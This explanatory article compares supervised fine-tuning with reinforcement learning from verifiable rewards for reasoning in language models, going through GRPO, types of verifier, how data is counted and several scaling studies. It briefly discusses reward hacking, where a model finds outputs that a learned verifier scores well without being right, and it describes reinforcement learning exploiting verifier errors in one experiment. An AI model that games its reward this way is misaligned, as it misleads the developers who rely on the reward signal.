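# Training language models to reason with and without verifiers, and how the gap changes with training data

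## The two kinds of training and how the gap between them is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous amount of existing text. The resulting model, called the base model, can often solve a mathematics or programming problem if it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, but not reliably. Further training aims to make it reliable.

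There are two main kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts, a verifier checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A verifier is anything that checks whether an answer or a solution is correct, such as a program that compares two numbers, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or another trained model.

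Researchers disagree about whether training works better with or without verifiers, and even more about how the gap changes as training data grows. Some think training with verifiers works better and that its advantage grows with more data. Others think that imitating a sufficiently strong teacher is enough, or that training needs a reward but no verifier. Part of the disagreement is about words, because researchers use "verifier-free", "data" and "gap" in several senses.

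### One problem, trained on twice

A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? This problem resembles those in GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced the collection.

For SFT, the training set holds the question together with a full solution, say "6 × 8 = 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18. The answer is 18." Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss

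$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the solution, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives to that token after the question and the tokens before it. If the model gives "48" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gives the minus sign only 0.2, because it leaned towards adding the 30, the minus sign adds 1.61 and produces the larger correction. Nothing in the formula registers whether 18 is right. A solution that ended in 81 would go through the same procedure, and incidental wording ("rolls" where another writer would have put "buns") counts just as the arithmetic does.

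A survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, likens this to behaviour cloning in robotics and points to a shared weakness. The model trains only on text the demonstrator wrote, so once it makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training set, and errors compound.

For RLVR, the training set needs only the question and the answer, 18. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the trained model of human preferences that scores each output with a verification function. The model being trained samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, and the verification function gives each a reward of 1 or 0.

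The most common way to turn those rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek. Each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r_i is the reward of the i-th rollout, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all G rollouts in the group.

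If the model makes four attempts at the baker's problem and one succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 30 = 18 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6 × 8 = 48; 48 + 30 = 78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 + 8 = 14; 30 − 14 = 16 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 30 = 12 | 0 | −0.58 |

(This is the standard deviation with G in the denominator, as Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, write it. With G − 1 the advantages would be +1.5 and −0.5.)

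The update then raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in a rollout in proportion to that rollout's advantage. The full objective also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, to limit how far a single batch can move the model, and penalizes drift from a reference model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

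In the example, the second rollout multiplied correctly, but "6 × 8 = 48" gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the mistaken addition after it. Training favors correct steps only on average, over many rollouts, because they appear more often in solutions that succeed. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the problem in that round. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes this as a practical limit on hard problems, where most rollouts score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight, so a single success among sixteen attempts would have an advantage of 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases.

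Jiang and colleagues write SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is 1/π_θ(y|x) if the model reproduces the demonstration token for token, and zero otherwise. A rollout that reached 18 by a valid route in different words would therefore get zero reward.

### What a verifier checks, and when

A few lines of code can check the baker's problem by finding the last number in the answer and comparing it with 18. Programmatic verifiers like this need little compute and are consistent, but they exist only where somebody can write down the rule, and even in mathematics the rule can be hard to get right. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference answer of 8/5, which a model might also write as 1.6 or in typesetting code. A learned verifier, meaning a model trained to judge answers, can recognise such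 equivalents and can work in law or medicine, where no rule is available. However, the developer must keep a second model in memory during training, and the model being trained may find outputs that score well without being right, which researchers call reward hacking.

Verifiers also differ in what they check. An outcome verifier judges the final answer, while a process verifier judges each step. Suppose the fourth rollout had read "6 × 8 = 46; 46 − 30 = 18", where two errors cancel. An outcome verifier would pass it. The group would then have two rewards of 1, the advantages would become +1 and −1, and training would reinforce the flawed solution as much as the sound one. A process verifier could mark the first step wrong. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each step ends with a reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow.

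Some verifiers don't fit neatly into one category. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier that gives a score after every token, which looks like process checking, but they based its training labels entirely on final answers. They note that flawed solutions that reach the right number are therefore false positives in the training data.

Methods also differ in when they use the verifier. RLVR uses the verifier's judgement in the training update. In rejection sampling, the model samples solutions, the verifier discards those with wrong answers, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest. In best-of-N, the verifier works at test time, when the model produces N solutions to a new question and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-N. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled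 them by final answer and trained a verifier on the labels. For each test problem, they sampled 100 candidates and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and requires extra sampling on every question. Comparing one answer from a fine-tuned model with the best of 100 answers therefore partly measures the effect of using more computation at test time.

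### Three meanings of "verifier-free"

In the strictest usage, verifier-free training uses only demonstrations and no reward. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as imitating an expert's solutions without ever querying a correctness signal. "Demonstration-only training" is a clearer name. For the baker's problem, it requires someone to write out the solution.

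Zhou and colleagues also use "verifier-free" for a method that is entirely reinforcement learning. Their model samples only the reasoning. The training program then appends the reference answer, 18, and uses the probability the model assigns to it as the reward. That probability might be 0.95 after "6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 30 =" and 0.03 after "6 + 8 = 14". This is a checker-free reward because no program or judge compares an answer with the reference, but it still requires a reference answer. If exactly one string counts as correct, the probability equals the average 0/1 reward the model would earn by sampling many answers after the same reasoning. *DARL* (2026) also uses "verifier-free reward" in this sense.

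In the loosest usage, there is no reference answer either, only the question, and the reward comes from the model's own outputs. One version rewards agreement with the majority answer in the group, and another rewards the model's confidence. The method of Wen and colleagues favours solutions that would produce only a small gradient if the model trained on them. Majority-vote rewards can be mostly correct even when most of the majority answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a majority-vote run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. This is possible because when the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly get a reward of zero.

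These differences determine which claims a result can support. Zhou and colleagues found that their verifier-free method matched or beat training with a verifier on several benchmarks. Setlur and colleagues proved that verifier-free methods fall behind under certain conditions. The findings are compatible because the theorem does not cover methods with a checker-free reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) similarly separates reward-based methods that remove the checker but keep a reference answer from those that use neither.

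Rejection sampling is a borderline case because a verifier selects the solutions used for SFT, but the SFT loss contains no reward. It makes more sense to count it as verifier-based, because it could not run without correctness judgements on the model's outputs. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes STaR, an early method of this family from 2022, as needing binary answer verification, and *DeepSeekMath* lists a rule-based reward for rejection sampling. Setlur and colleagues class it as verifier-free because of how the SFT step works, and in one of their experiments the "expert" is the base model with its wrong attempts filtered out.

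Rejection sampling doesn't learn from failed samples. On the four rollouts in the table, it gives weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, where GRPO gives +1.73 and three negative numbers. DeepSeekMath compared several such methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Early in training, filtering fresh samples from the current model did about as well as filtering samples from the initial model, and later it did clearly better. GRPO did better than both, but that comparison mixes two changes, since GRPO used graded scores from a trained reward model as well as negative weights. Still, if a checker has already filtered the SFT data, an experiment comparing "SFT" with "RL" measures the value of continuing to use the reward during training, not the value of having a verifier.

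### What counts as one item of data

Studies that plot performance against "training data" measure it in at least four units: prompts (with or without a reference answer), demonstrations, labelled rollouts, and preference pairs, which are two outputs for one prompt with the better one marked. The choice of unit can change the count a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, so their verifier learned from 7,500 items if we count problems, or 750,000 if we count solutions. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early RLVR model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That comes to 5.3 million labelled rollouts. Setlur and colleagues compare n expert solutions with n labelled rollouts, which are equal only in number.

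A 0/1 reward carries at most one bit of information, reaching one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of one in four it carries 0.81 bits, and at one in a hundred about 0.08. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the total for k rollouts as k times the entropy of the reward, so the four attempts at the baker's problem yield about 3.2 bits. The baker's prompt with its answer has no fixed information content, because each new round of rollouts yields more bits from the same answer, 18. A single demonstration carries far more information than a single reward. If the model gives each token of a 20-token solution a probability of one half, the solution contains 20 bits that the model could not predict, and real solutions run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

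By this accounting, reinforcement learning looks too inefficient to work, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats its success as a puzzle. Morris and colleagues' plausible explanation is that most of the bits in a demonstration concern phrasing, layout and the order of steps, and SFT cannot distinguish these from the bits that matter, whereas the little information in a reward is all about the task. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model with only 13 trainable parameters started at 76% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 91%, and SFT to 83%. This fits their explanation, but the experiment directly measures how much a model must store, not how many examples it must see. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists it as an open question when binary rewards are statistically sufficient and when training needs richer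 labels.

The effort and computation needed to produce a training example don't track how much information it carries either. The blog post *bits per sample* splits learning efficiency into samples per unit of computation and bits per sample, and these two factors can vary independently between methods. A demonstration takes its author's effort or a teacher model's computing time, while a labelled rollout has to be sampled and checked. A prompt with an answer only has to be produced once and can then be used to generate any number of new rollouts, though each takes more computation to sample.

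### Three measures of the gap

A_V(n) is the accuracy of verifier-based training on n items, and A_D(n) is the accuracy of demonstration-only training on the same number. The most familiar measure of the gap is the accuracy difference at equal data, A_V(n) − A_D(n). A second measure is the data ratio, which is how many times more items demonstration-only training needs than verifier-based training to reach a given accuracy. A third compares slopes, the points of accuracy each method gains when its data grows tenfold. The figures below are invented.

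| Training items | Demonstration-only accuracy | Verifier-based accuracy | Difference | Demonstrations needed to match the verifier | Data ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 75% | 5 points | beyond the table | unknown |

Whether the gap between the two curves closes or widens from 1,000 to 10,000 items depends on the measure. The accuracy difference halves, while the data ratio rises from 10 to 100. Demonstrations have the steeper slope, gaining 20 points against the verifier's 10, but remain behind throughout. The measures conflict because both curves flatten, and once accuracy is rising slowly, it takes a vast amount of data to make up a difference of a few points. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so the difference between two methods that both approach 100% will shrink towards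 zero whatever happens to the ratio.

The data ratio also depends on the unit used to count data. If the verifier-based items in the table are prompts with 16 rollouts each, the 1,000 prompts that match 10,000 demonstrations become 16,000 rollouts. The ratio at that point drops from 10 to about 0.6, which makes demonstrations look more data-efficient. At 70% accuracy, the ratio drops from 100 to about 6. It still grows tenfold between the two points, because multiplying every verifier-based count by 16 shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. A change of unit therefore affects claims about slopes and trends less than claims about which method is ahead, provided that the number of rollouts per prompt stays fixed.

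Published results use all of these measures and a few others. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that their largest fine-tuned model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of the test problems. They also described the benefit of a verifier as roughly equal to that of making the model 30 times larger. Setlur and colleagues measure the difference in expected reward, where a solution earns more the sooner it reaches the answer. They study how that difference grows as the amount of data and the permitted length of a solution increase together.

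## Experiments in which verifiers gain more from added data

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained models on increasingly large parts of GSM8K and found that a system with a verifier gained more from the added problems than a fine-tuned model did. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, first on an artificial puzzle and then on competition mathematics. Neither group compared supervised fine-tuning with full reinforcement learning on real problems. Several other groups have since made that comparison, and their results conflict.

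### Grade-school arithmetic, 2021

Cobbe and colleagues used the 6-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For the baseline, they fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions for 20 passes and took a single answer to each test problem. For the verifier system, they used their best-of-100 method, fine-tuning the generator for only two passes and training the verifier for one pass over its labelled solutions.

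Training stops after two passes to keep the model's solutions varied. With longer training, the 6-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell. A model that has seen the same solutions many times becomes overconfident and repeats itself, which leaves a verifier little to choose from.

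On small training sets, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it overfitted to the correct answers before it learned anything general about sound reasoning. With more problems, the verifier system outperformed fine-tuning, eventually by a large margin. The 175-billion-parameter model needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter model before the verifier system overtook fine-tuning. On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

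The gap clearly grows with data in this experiment, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the verifier's judgement. Both systems learned from the same human-written solutions, so the experiment compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations plus a verifier. The verifier system also had 100 times as many solutions to learn from and 100 attempts at every test problem.

The extra attempts probably don't explain all of the verifiers' advantage. When the answer was chosen by a vote among the top-ranked solutions, the best results with 100 samples came from counting only the top three to five, which suggests that the ranking carried useful information. However, the baseline could have been stronger. The main comparison used no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting). Adding it improved fine-tuning significantly but only slightly helped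 verifiers that score each token, the kind used in the main comparison.

### A puzzle with a controllable base model

Setlur and colleagues built a puzzle to control how varied the base model's solutions were. The prompt is five numbers between 1 and 10. A hidden rule doubles each number and adds 5, and the model succeeds if it writes the five results in a row somewhere in its output. For the prompt 3, 1, 7, 2, 6, the target is 11, 7, 19, 9, 17.

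The reward is higher when the model completes the target sooner. The model may write H tokens, and it earns one point for the token that completes the target and one for each token after that. With H = 10, a model that writes the target immediately completes it at the fifth token and earns six points, the maximum. A model that makes a false start and completes the target at the eighth token earns three points, a normalised score of 0.5.

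The researchers first fine-tuned GPT2-xl, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 200,000 samples from a mixture of hand-designed procedures. Some of these procedures go almost straight to the target, while others make repeated false starts. As a result, the fine-tuned model solves the same problem quickly on some attempts and slowly on others. The paper uses the term "heterogeneity" for how much solutions to one problem vary in the reward they go on to earn.

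For SFT, the researchers sampled from the base model until it produced a correct solution to each prompt, then trained on those solutions. For reinforcement learning, they sampled from the base model without filtering, labelled each sample with its reward, and trained a second GPT2-xl to predict the reward. They then used the predicted rewards to train the base model with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes high-reward samples more likely.

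With the data fixed at 1,024 items, SFT fell further behind the expert it was imitating as the token budget H grew. The expert here is the base model with its failures removed. Reinforcement learning nearly matched that expert until H became large. With H fixed at 64, more data improved both methods, but reinforcement learning improved much faster. When data and H grew together, the gap between the two methods widened faster than linearly, as the paper's theorem predicts.

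The data budget n in this experiment counts only labels from the true reward. It excludes the further 1.28 million rollouts that REINFORCE generated (20,000 updates of 64 attempts each), all of which the learned verifier scored. This count is reasonable if labels are much harder to get than compute, but reinforcement learning used far more data than SFT if rollouts are counted.

The result also reversed, with SFT beating reinforcement learning, when the researchers made the base model less heterogeneous while keeping its average performance roughly the same. The likely reason is that a verifier trained on a narrow range of solutions is accurate only within that range. Reinforcement learning then moved the model outside it and exploited the verifier's mistakes. A narrow base model may also produce few solutions much better than its average for reinforcement learning to reinforce. In a separate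 test across token budgets, training on the true reward showed that verifier errors caused most of reinforcement learning's shortfall. An exact checker might therefore remove some or all of the reversal.

### Competition mathematics with Llama models

The larger experiment used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Its base models were two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which Setlur and colleagues had already fine-tuned on MATH. They varied n from 4,096 to 65,536 and H from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The larger values of n exceed the number of problems in MATH, so n here counts solutions, with several per problem.

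Each SFT trace consisted of a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one, all sampled from the base model and each up to 512 tokens long. A model trained on these traces learns to try a solution, reject it and try again until its budget runs out. At test time, the final answer was chosen by majority vote among the model's successive answers.

The verifier-based method, best-of-N, used a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether a solution was correct. N grew in proportion to the token budget H, so 4,096 tokens allowed about eight full-length solutions.

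With 16,384 training items, best-of-N used test-time tokens eight times as efficiently as SFT. With the budget fixed at 4,096 tokens, it used training data six times as efficiently. The sixfold advantage was measured at only one token budget, so it does not establish a trend by itself. However, when the training set size n and the token budget H increased together, the accuracy gap grew faster than linearly in log H.

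The paper presents that curve as confirming its theorem, in which the reward gap grows in proportion to √H. The curve is compatible with the theorem but doesn't establish the growth rate, because √H and (log H)² both bend upwards when plotted against log H, even though √H quadruples between 512 and 8,192 tokens and (log H)² only about doubles. The plot also shows accuracy, whereas the theorem concerns a reward that depends on speed as well.

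The researchers sorted problems by heterogeneity and compared the methods at a budget of 1,024 tokens. SFT did better on the least heterogeneous problems, and best-of-N was clearly ahead on the most heterogeneous ones. Best-of-N won on average because most problems in MATH lay towards the heterogeneous end. It led on those problems even though the budget allowed only about two full-length solutions for the verifier to choose from.

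The theorem also assumes anti-concentration, which means that the base model has a fair chance of sampling a solution clearly better than its own average on the problem. On both easy and hard MATH problems, about a quarter of the correct solutions cleared the required margin, so the probability that a random attempt clears it is about a quarter of the model's accuracy. This is about 20% for a problem the model solves 80% of the time, and about 2.5% for one it solves 10% of the time.

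The MATH experiment's biggest weakness is its lack of reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run it at the larger token budgets, and treat best-of-N as a stand-in for its first few steps. Unlike best-of-N, however, RLVR improves the model's single answers. The experiment also compares independent attempts with a chain of revisions in which each attempt follows earlier wrong ones. A third arm, in which independent attempts vote without any verifier, would show how much of the eightfold advantage comes from independence alone.

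SFT was also at a disadvantage. The base model could already write everything in the demonstrations, and a trace with three failed attempts and one success is mostly failed work. Supporters of imitation usually have better demonstrations in mind, written by a much stronger model.

The comparison with s1 partly answers this objection. The s1 model learned from reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini, and its developers control how long it reasons at test time with a technique called budget forcing. Setlur and colleagues compared this with best-of-N at equal total tokens, using short solutions of 512 tokens on MATH and 1,024 on the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Best-of-N was more accurate across the budgets they tested, so the verifier's advantage doesn't depend entirely on weak demonstrations. However, the training data stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't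 show that the verifier's lead grows with data. A tight token limit may also hurt a model trained to reason at length more than one that writes short solutions.

Finally, the models are small and old, and size seems to matter. *LUMOS* (2026), which compares the two kinds of training at several model sizes, reports that RLVR's advantage in mathematical reasoning narrows substantially at 32 billion parameters. The gap at that size is still a large 12 points on GSM8K test problems, with RLVR at 87.6% and the other method at 75.6%.

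### SFT and RLVR on the same growing set of problems

A more direct test is to train one base model separately with SFT and RLVR on the same problems, and to increase the number of problems. Two studies have done this, with opposite results.

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen models that take images as well as text on mathematics problems with diagrams. The demonstrations were correct solutions from 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model and benchmark. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse.

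This is the best evidence from a matched experiment that training with a verifier gains more from added data, but the resulting lead is small. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000, so much of GRPO's faster improvement only brought it level with SFT. The accuracies below are averages over four benchmarks after training on the full sets, which held about 50,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 for reinforcement learning. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, discards groups of rollouts that are all correct or all incorrect.

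| Base model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only with the strongest base model. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model fails on nearly every attempt, so most groups of rollouts provide no learning signal. They also found that training longer does not make up for having too little data. In GRPO runs on 5,000 and 10,000 examples, the reward on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on test benchmarks peaked and then declined.

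In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on text problems in mathematics and the sciences. SFT outperformed GRPO as the amount of data grew. The base model averaged 27.9% over four benchmarks of general reasoning. Training on one full dataset raised this to 37.6% with GRPO and 41.8% with SFT. Training on the other raised it to 32.6% with GRPO and 37.7% with SFT. SFT also led in mathematics, most clearly on the 2025 AIME, where it scored 23.3% after training on the second dataset, compared with 14.0% for GRPO.

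Hu and colleagues argue that scientific problems need facts and formulas, which a model can copy from a demonstration but will rarely discover by trial and error. That seems right for the sciences but less convincing for the AIME, which depends more on finding a method. Another possible reason is that their reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from more data early on. When training started from the base model, the training reward rose for about 40 steps, or about 5,000 problems at 128 per step, and then levelled off.

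The demonstrations came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The paper calls it a moderate teacher because it is the same size as the student, but unlike the student, it had already undergone post-training. If that post-training included verifier-based rewards, the student would get some of their benefit through the demonstrations. GRPO started without the benefit of that post-training and used another trained model to judge its answers.

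The two studies found conflicting trends. They differ in subject matter, teacher, verifier and base model, and neither study shows which of these matters most. Both used demonstrations from an already capable model, so neither tests the theorem's setting, where the expert must stay close to the base model.

### Matching rollouts instead of problems

GRPO may sample eight solutions for every one in the SFT data, even when both methods train on the same problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how much this matters. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the same base model was trained with SFT on datasets matched to the GRPO run in different ways.

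In mathematics, one correct solution per problem was enough for SFT to perform about as well as GRPO. The difference lay in how well the training carried over to twelve other benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense. The base model averaged 33.8% on these and GRPO raised it to 43.8%. The SFT results depended on both the number of solutions and their source:

| Size of the SFT dataset | Solutions from Qwen3-14B | Solutions from the GRPO-trained model | Best mixture |
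|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem (about 15,000) | 34.9% | 38.7% | 40.1% |
| As many solutions as GRPO had rollouts (about 138,000) | 36.7% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

SFT performed slightly worse than GRPO when trained on an intermediate dataset with about 39,600 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced. The largest dataset added about 98,600 solutions with wrong final answers, and SFT still improved, perhaps because many of those solutions contain correct steps.

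The additional solutions helped because they were varied, not just because the model trained for longer. When Hou and colleagues kept the computation about the same but repeated a smaller set of solutions, performance on the other benchmarks fell. They used another language model to label the methods in each solution and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, a model trained only on solutions with common methods used rare methods successfully 40 times, compared with 108 times for a model trained without that restriction.

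The gap between SFT and GRPO shrank from 5.1 points to 0.1 when SFT had more solutions from the GRPO-trained model, but GRPO's own dataset stayed the same size throughout. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can catch up with a fixed GRPO run, but it doesn't test whether verifiers win by more when both datasets grow. SFT also caught up by learning from a model that had already been through GRPO. With Qwen3-14B as the only teacher, nine times as many solutions narrowed the gap only from 8.9 points to 7.1.

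Even the 8.9 points may not all reflect better reasoning. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%, yet the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, and 0.8% on an extended version of the test. Scores that low suggest that the grading program often failed to find an answer in the output. These two benchmarks account for about 6.3 of the 8.9 points, so GRPO may have taught the model to finish with a readable answer as much as it taught it to reason.

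*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares full reinforcement learning (GRPO) with SFT on the base model's own correct solutions, which is the closest comparison to the missing half of the MATH experiment. In each problem, the model applies a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and reports a count, sum or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems of mixed difficulty, with 19,200 sampled attempts for each method. On new problems, the base model scored 67.3%, SFT 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Chaudhry tuned SFT with 27 trial runs and GRPO with none, so poor tuning of SFT can't explain the difference.

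Both methods used the checker, so the nine-point gap comes from how they used it. The experiment also suggests that sampling more from the same base model would add little, because most of the new correct solutions would be to easy problems. The base model rarely solves the hard problems, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions kept for SFT. GRPO made most of its gains on the hard problems, which it could learn from as soon as it began to solve them. In a related test on 73 of the problems, three rounds of SFT on fresh solutions from the improving model recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage. Chaudhry used only one size of problem set, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage grows with more problems.

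SFT does better when the additional solutions come from elsewhere. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 correct solutions per mathematics problem. With one solution per problem, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning when each model had a single attempt. With all the solutions, SFT alone solved more problems than reinforcement learning at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. The best single-attempt result came from SFT on all the solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

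The number of attempts can reverse the ranking even when the training data stay fixed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares SFT and DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same dataset of 103,000 problems for both. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256. A developer who can sample hundreds of answers and check them all would therefore prefer the SFT model here, despite its lower score with one attempt.

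## The proof that the gap widens, and what it assumes

Setlur and colleagues' experiments cover a limited range of token budgets and amounts of data, but they also prove a theorem that applies beyond that range. If the base model meets two conditions, a simple verifier-based method beats every demonstration-only method, and its lead grows roughly as √H as the data budget n and the token budget H increase together.

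The lead over demonstrations grows because H grows. If H is fixed, the same formulas imply that the absolute lead eventually shrinks as data grows, even though demonstrations fall further behind in relative terms. The proof also relies on a reward for speed, because every solution is correct in the cases it uses to show that demonstrations fall short.

### A reward for reaching the answer early

The proof treats writing as a series of decisions, known as a token-level Markov decision process. The state is the problem plus all the tokens written so far, and the decision is which token to write next. Adding that token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choices. The paper calls a complete attempt of H tokens a trace.

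The reward is the one from the number puzzle, which Setlur and colleagues call bi-level. Tokens earn 0 before the solution and 1 from then on, so a trace τ that reaches it at token T earns

$$r(\tau) = \begin{cases} H - T + 1 & \text{if } T \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With H = 100, a model that solves a problem at token 21 earns 80 points, and one that solves it at token 81 earns 20. Late answers earn so little that a model that solved every problem at the last possible token would average 1 point, less than the 2 points for a model that solved 2% of problems with its first token and failed the rest.

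### An expert close to the base model

The demonstration-only learner receives n traces from an expert, but the theorem doesn't allow just any expert. The expert has to stay within a distance κ of the base model, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_b) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_b(\tau \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right] \le \kappa$$

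Here π_e and π_b are the probabilities that the expert and the base model give to a trace, and the average also runs over problems. Suppose half of the base model's attempts are fast solutions that earn 80 points, and the other half are slow solutions that earn 20. An expert that writes fast solutions on three quarters of its attempts does so 1.5 times as often as the base model, and writes slow ones half as often. Both ratios differ from 1 by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5² = 0.25. An expert that always writes fast solutions is at distance 1.

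The distance grows quickly on hard problems. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, an expert that always solves it is at distance 99, even if its solutions look exactly like the base model's rare successes. Setlur and colleagues justify the limit on this distance by arguing that training on text far from what the base model would write can lead to memorisation and unstable optimisation. But the limit also excludes many of the strong teachers that supporters of imitation have in mind.

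### Heterogeneity and anti-concentration

The theorem's two conditions both concern how the reward varies when a model attempts the same problem repeatedly. Heterogeneity is

$$\sigma_{\pi,x}^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h)}\left[Q(s_h, a)\right]\right]$$

where Q(s_h, a) is the reward the model can expect from step h onwards if it writes token a in state s_h. Each term measures how much the choice of a single token matters. Setlur and colleagues prove that the sum equals the variance of the total reward across traces, so σ is simply the standard deviation of the reward on one problem. It can't exceed H/2.

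Anti-concentration concerns the chance of an unusually good attempt:

$$c_x(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi_b}\left[r(\tau) \ge \mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] + \sigma_{b,x}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here ε is the distance between the base model and the best permitted expert on problem x. As long as ε isn't too large, the threshold (the mean plus σ√ε) is the highest average reward that any model within distance ε can achieve. So c is the probability that one attempt by the base model earns at least the best nearby expert's average reward.

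The table gives three invented base models, with H = 100 and ε = 0.25.

| Rewards on repeated attempts | Mean | Heterogeneity σ | Average of best nearby expert | Attempts that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 80 on half, 20 on half | 50 | 30 | 65 | 50% |
| 100 on 1%, 0 on 99% | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1% |

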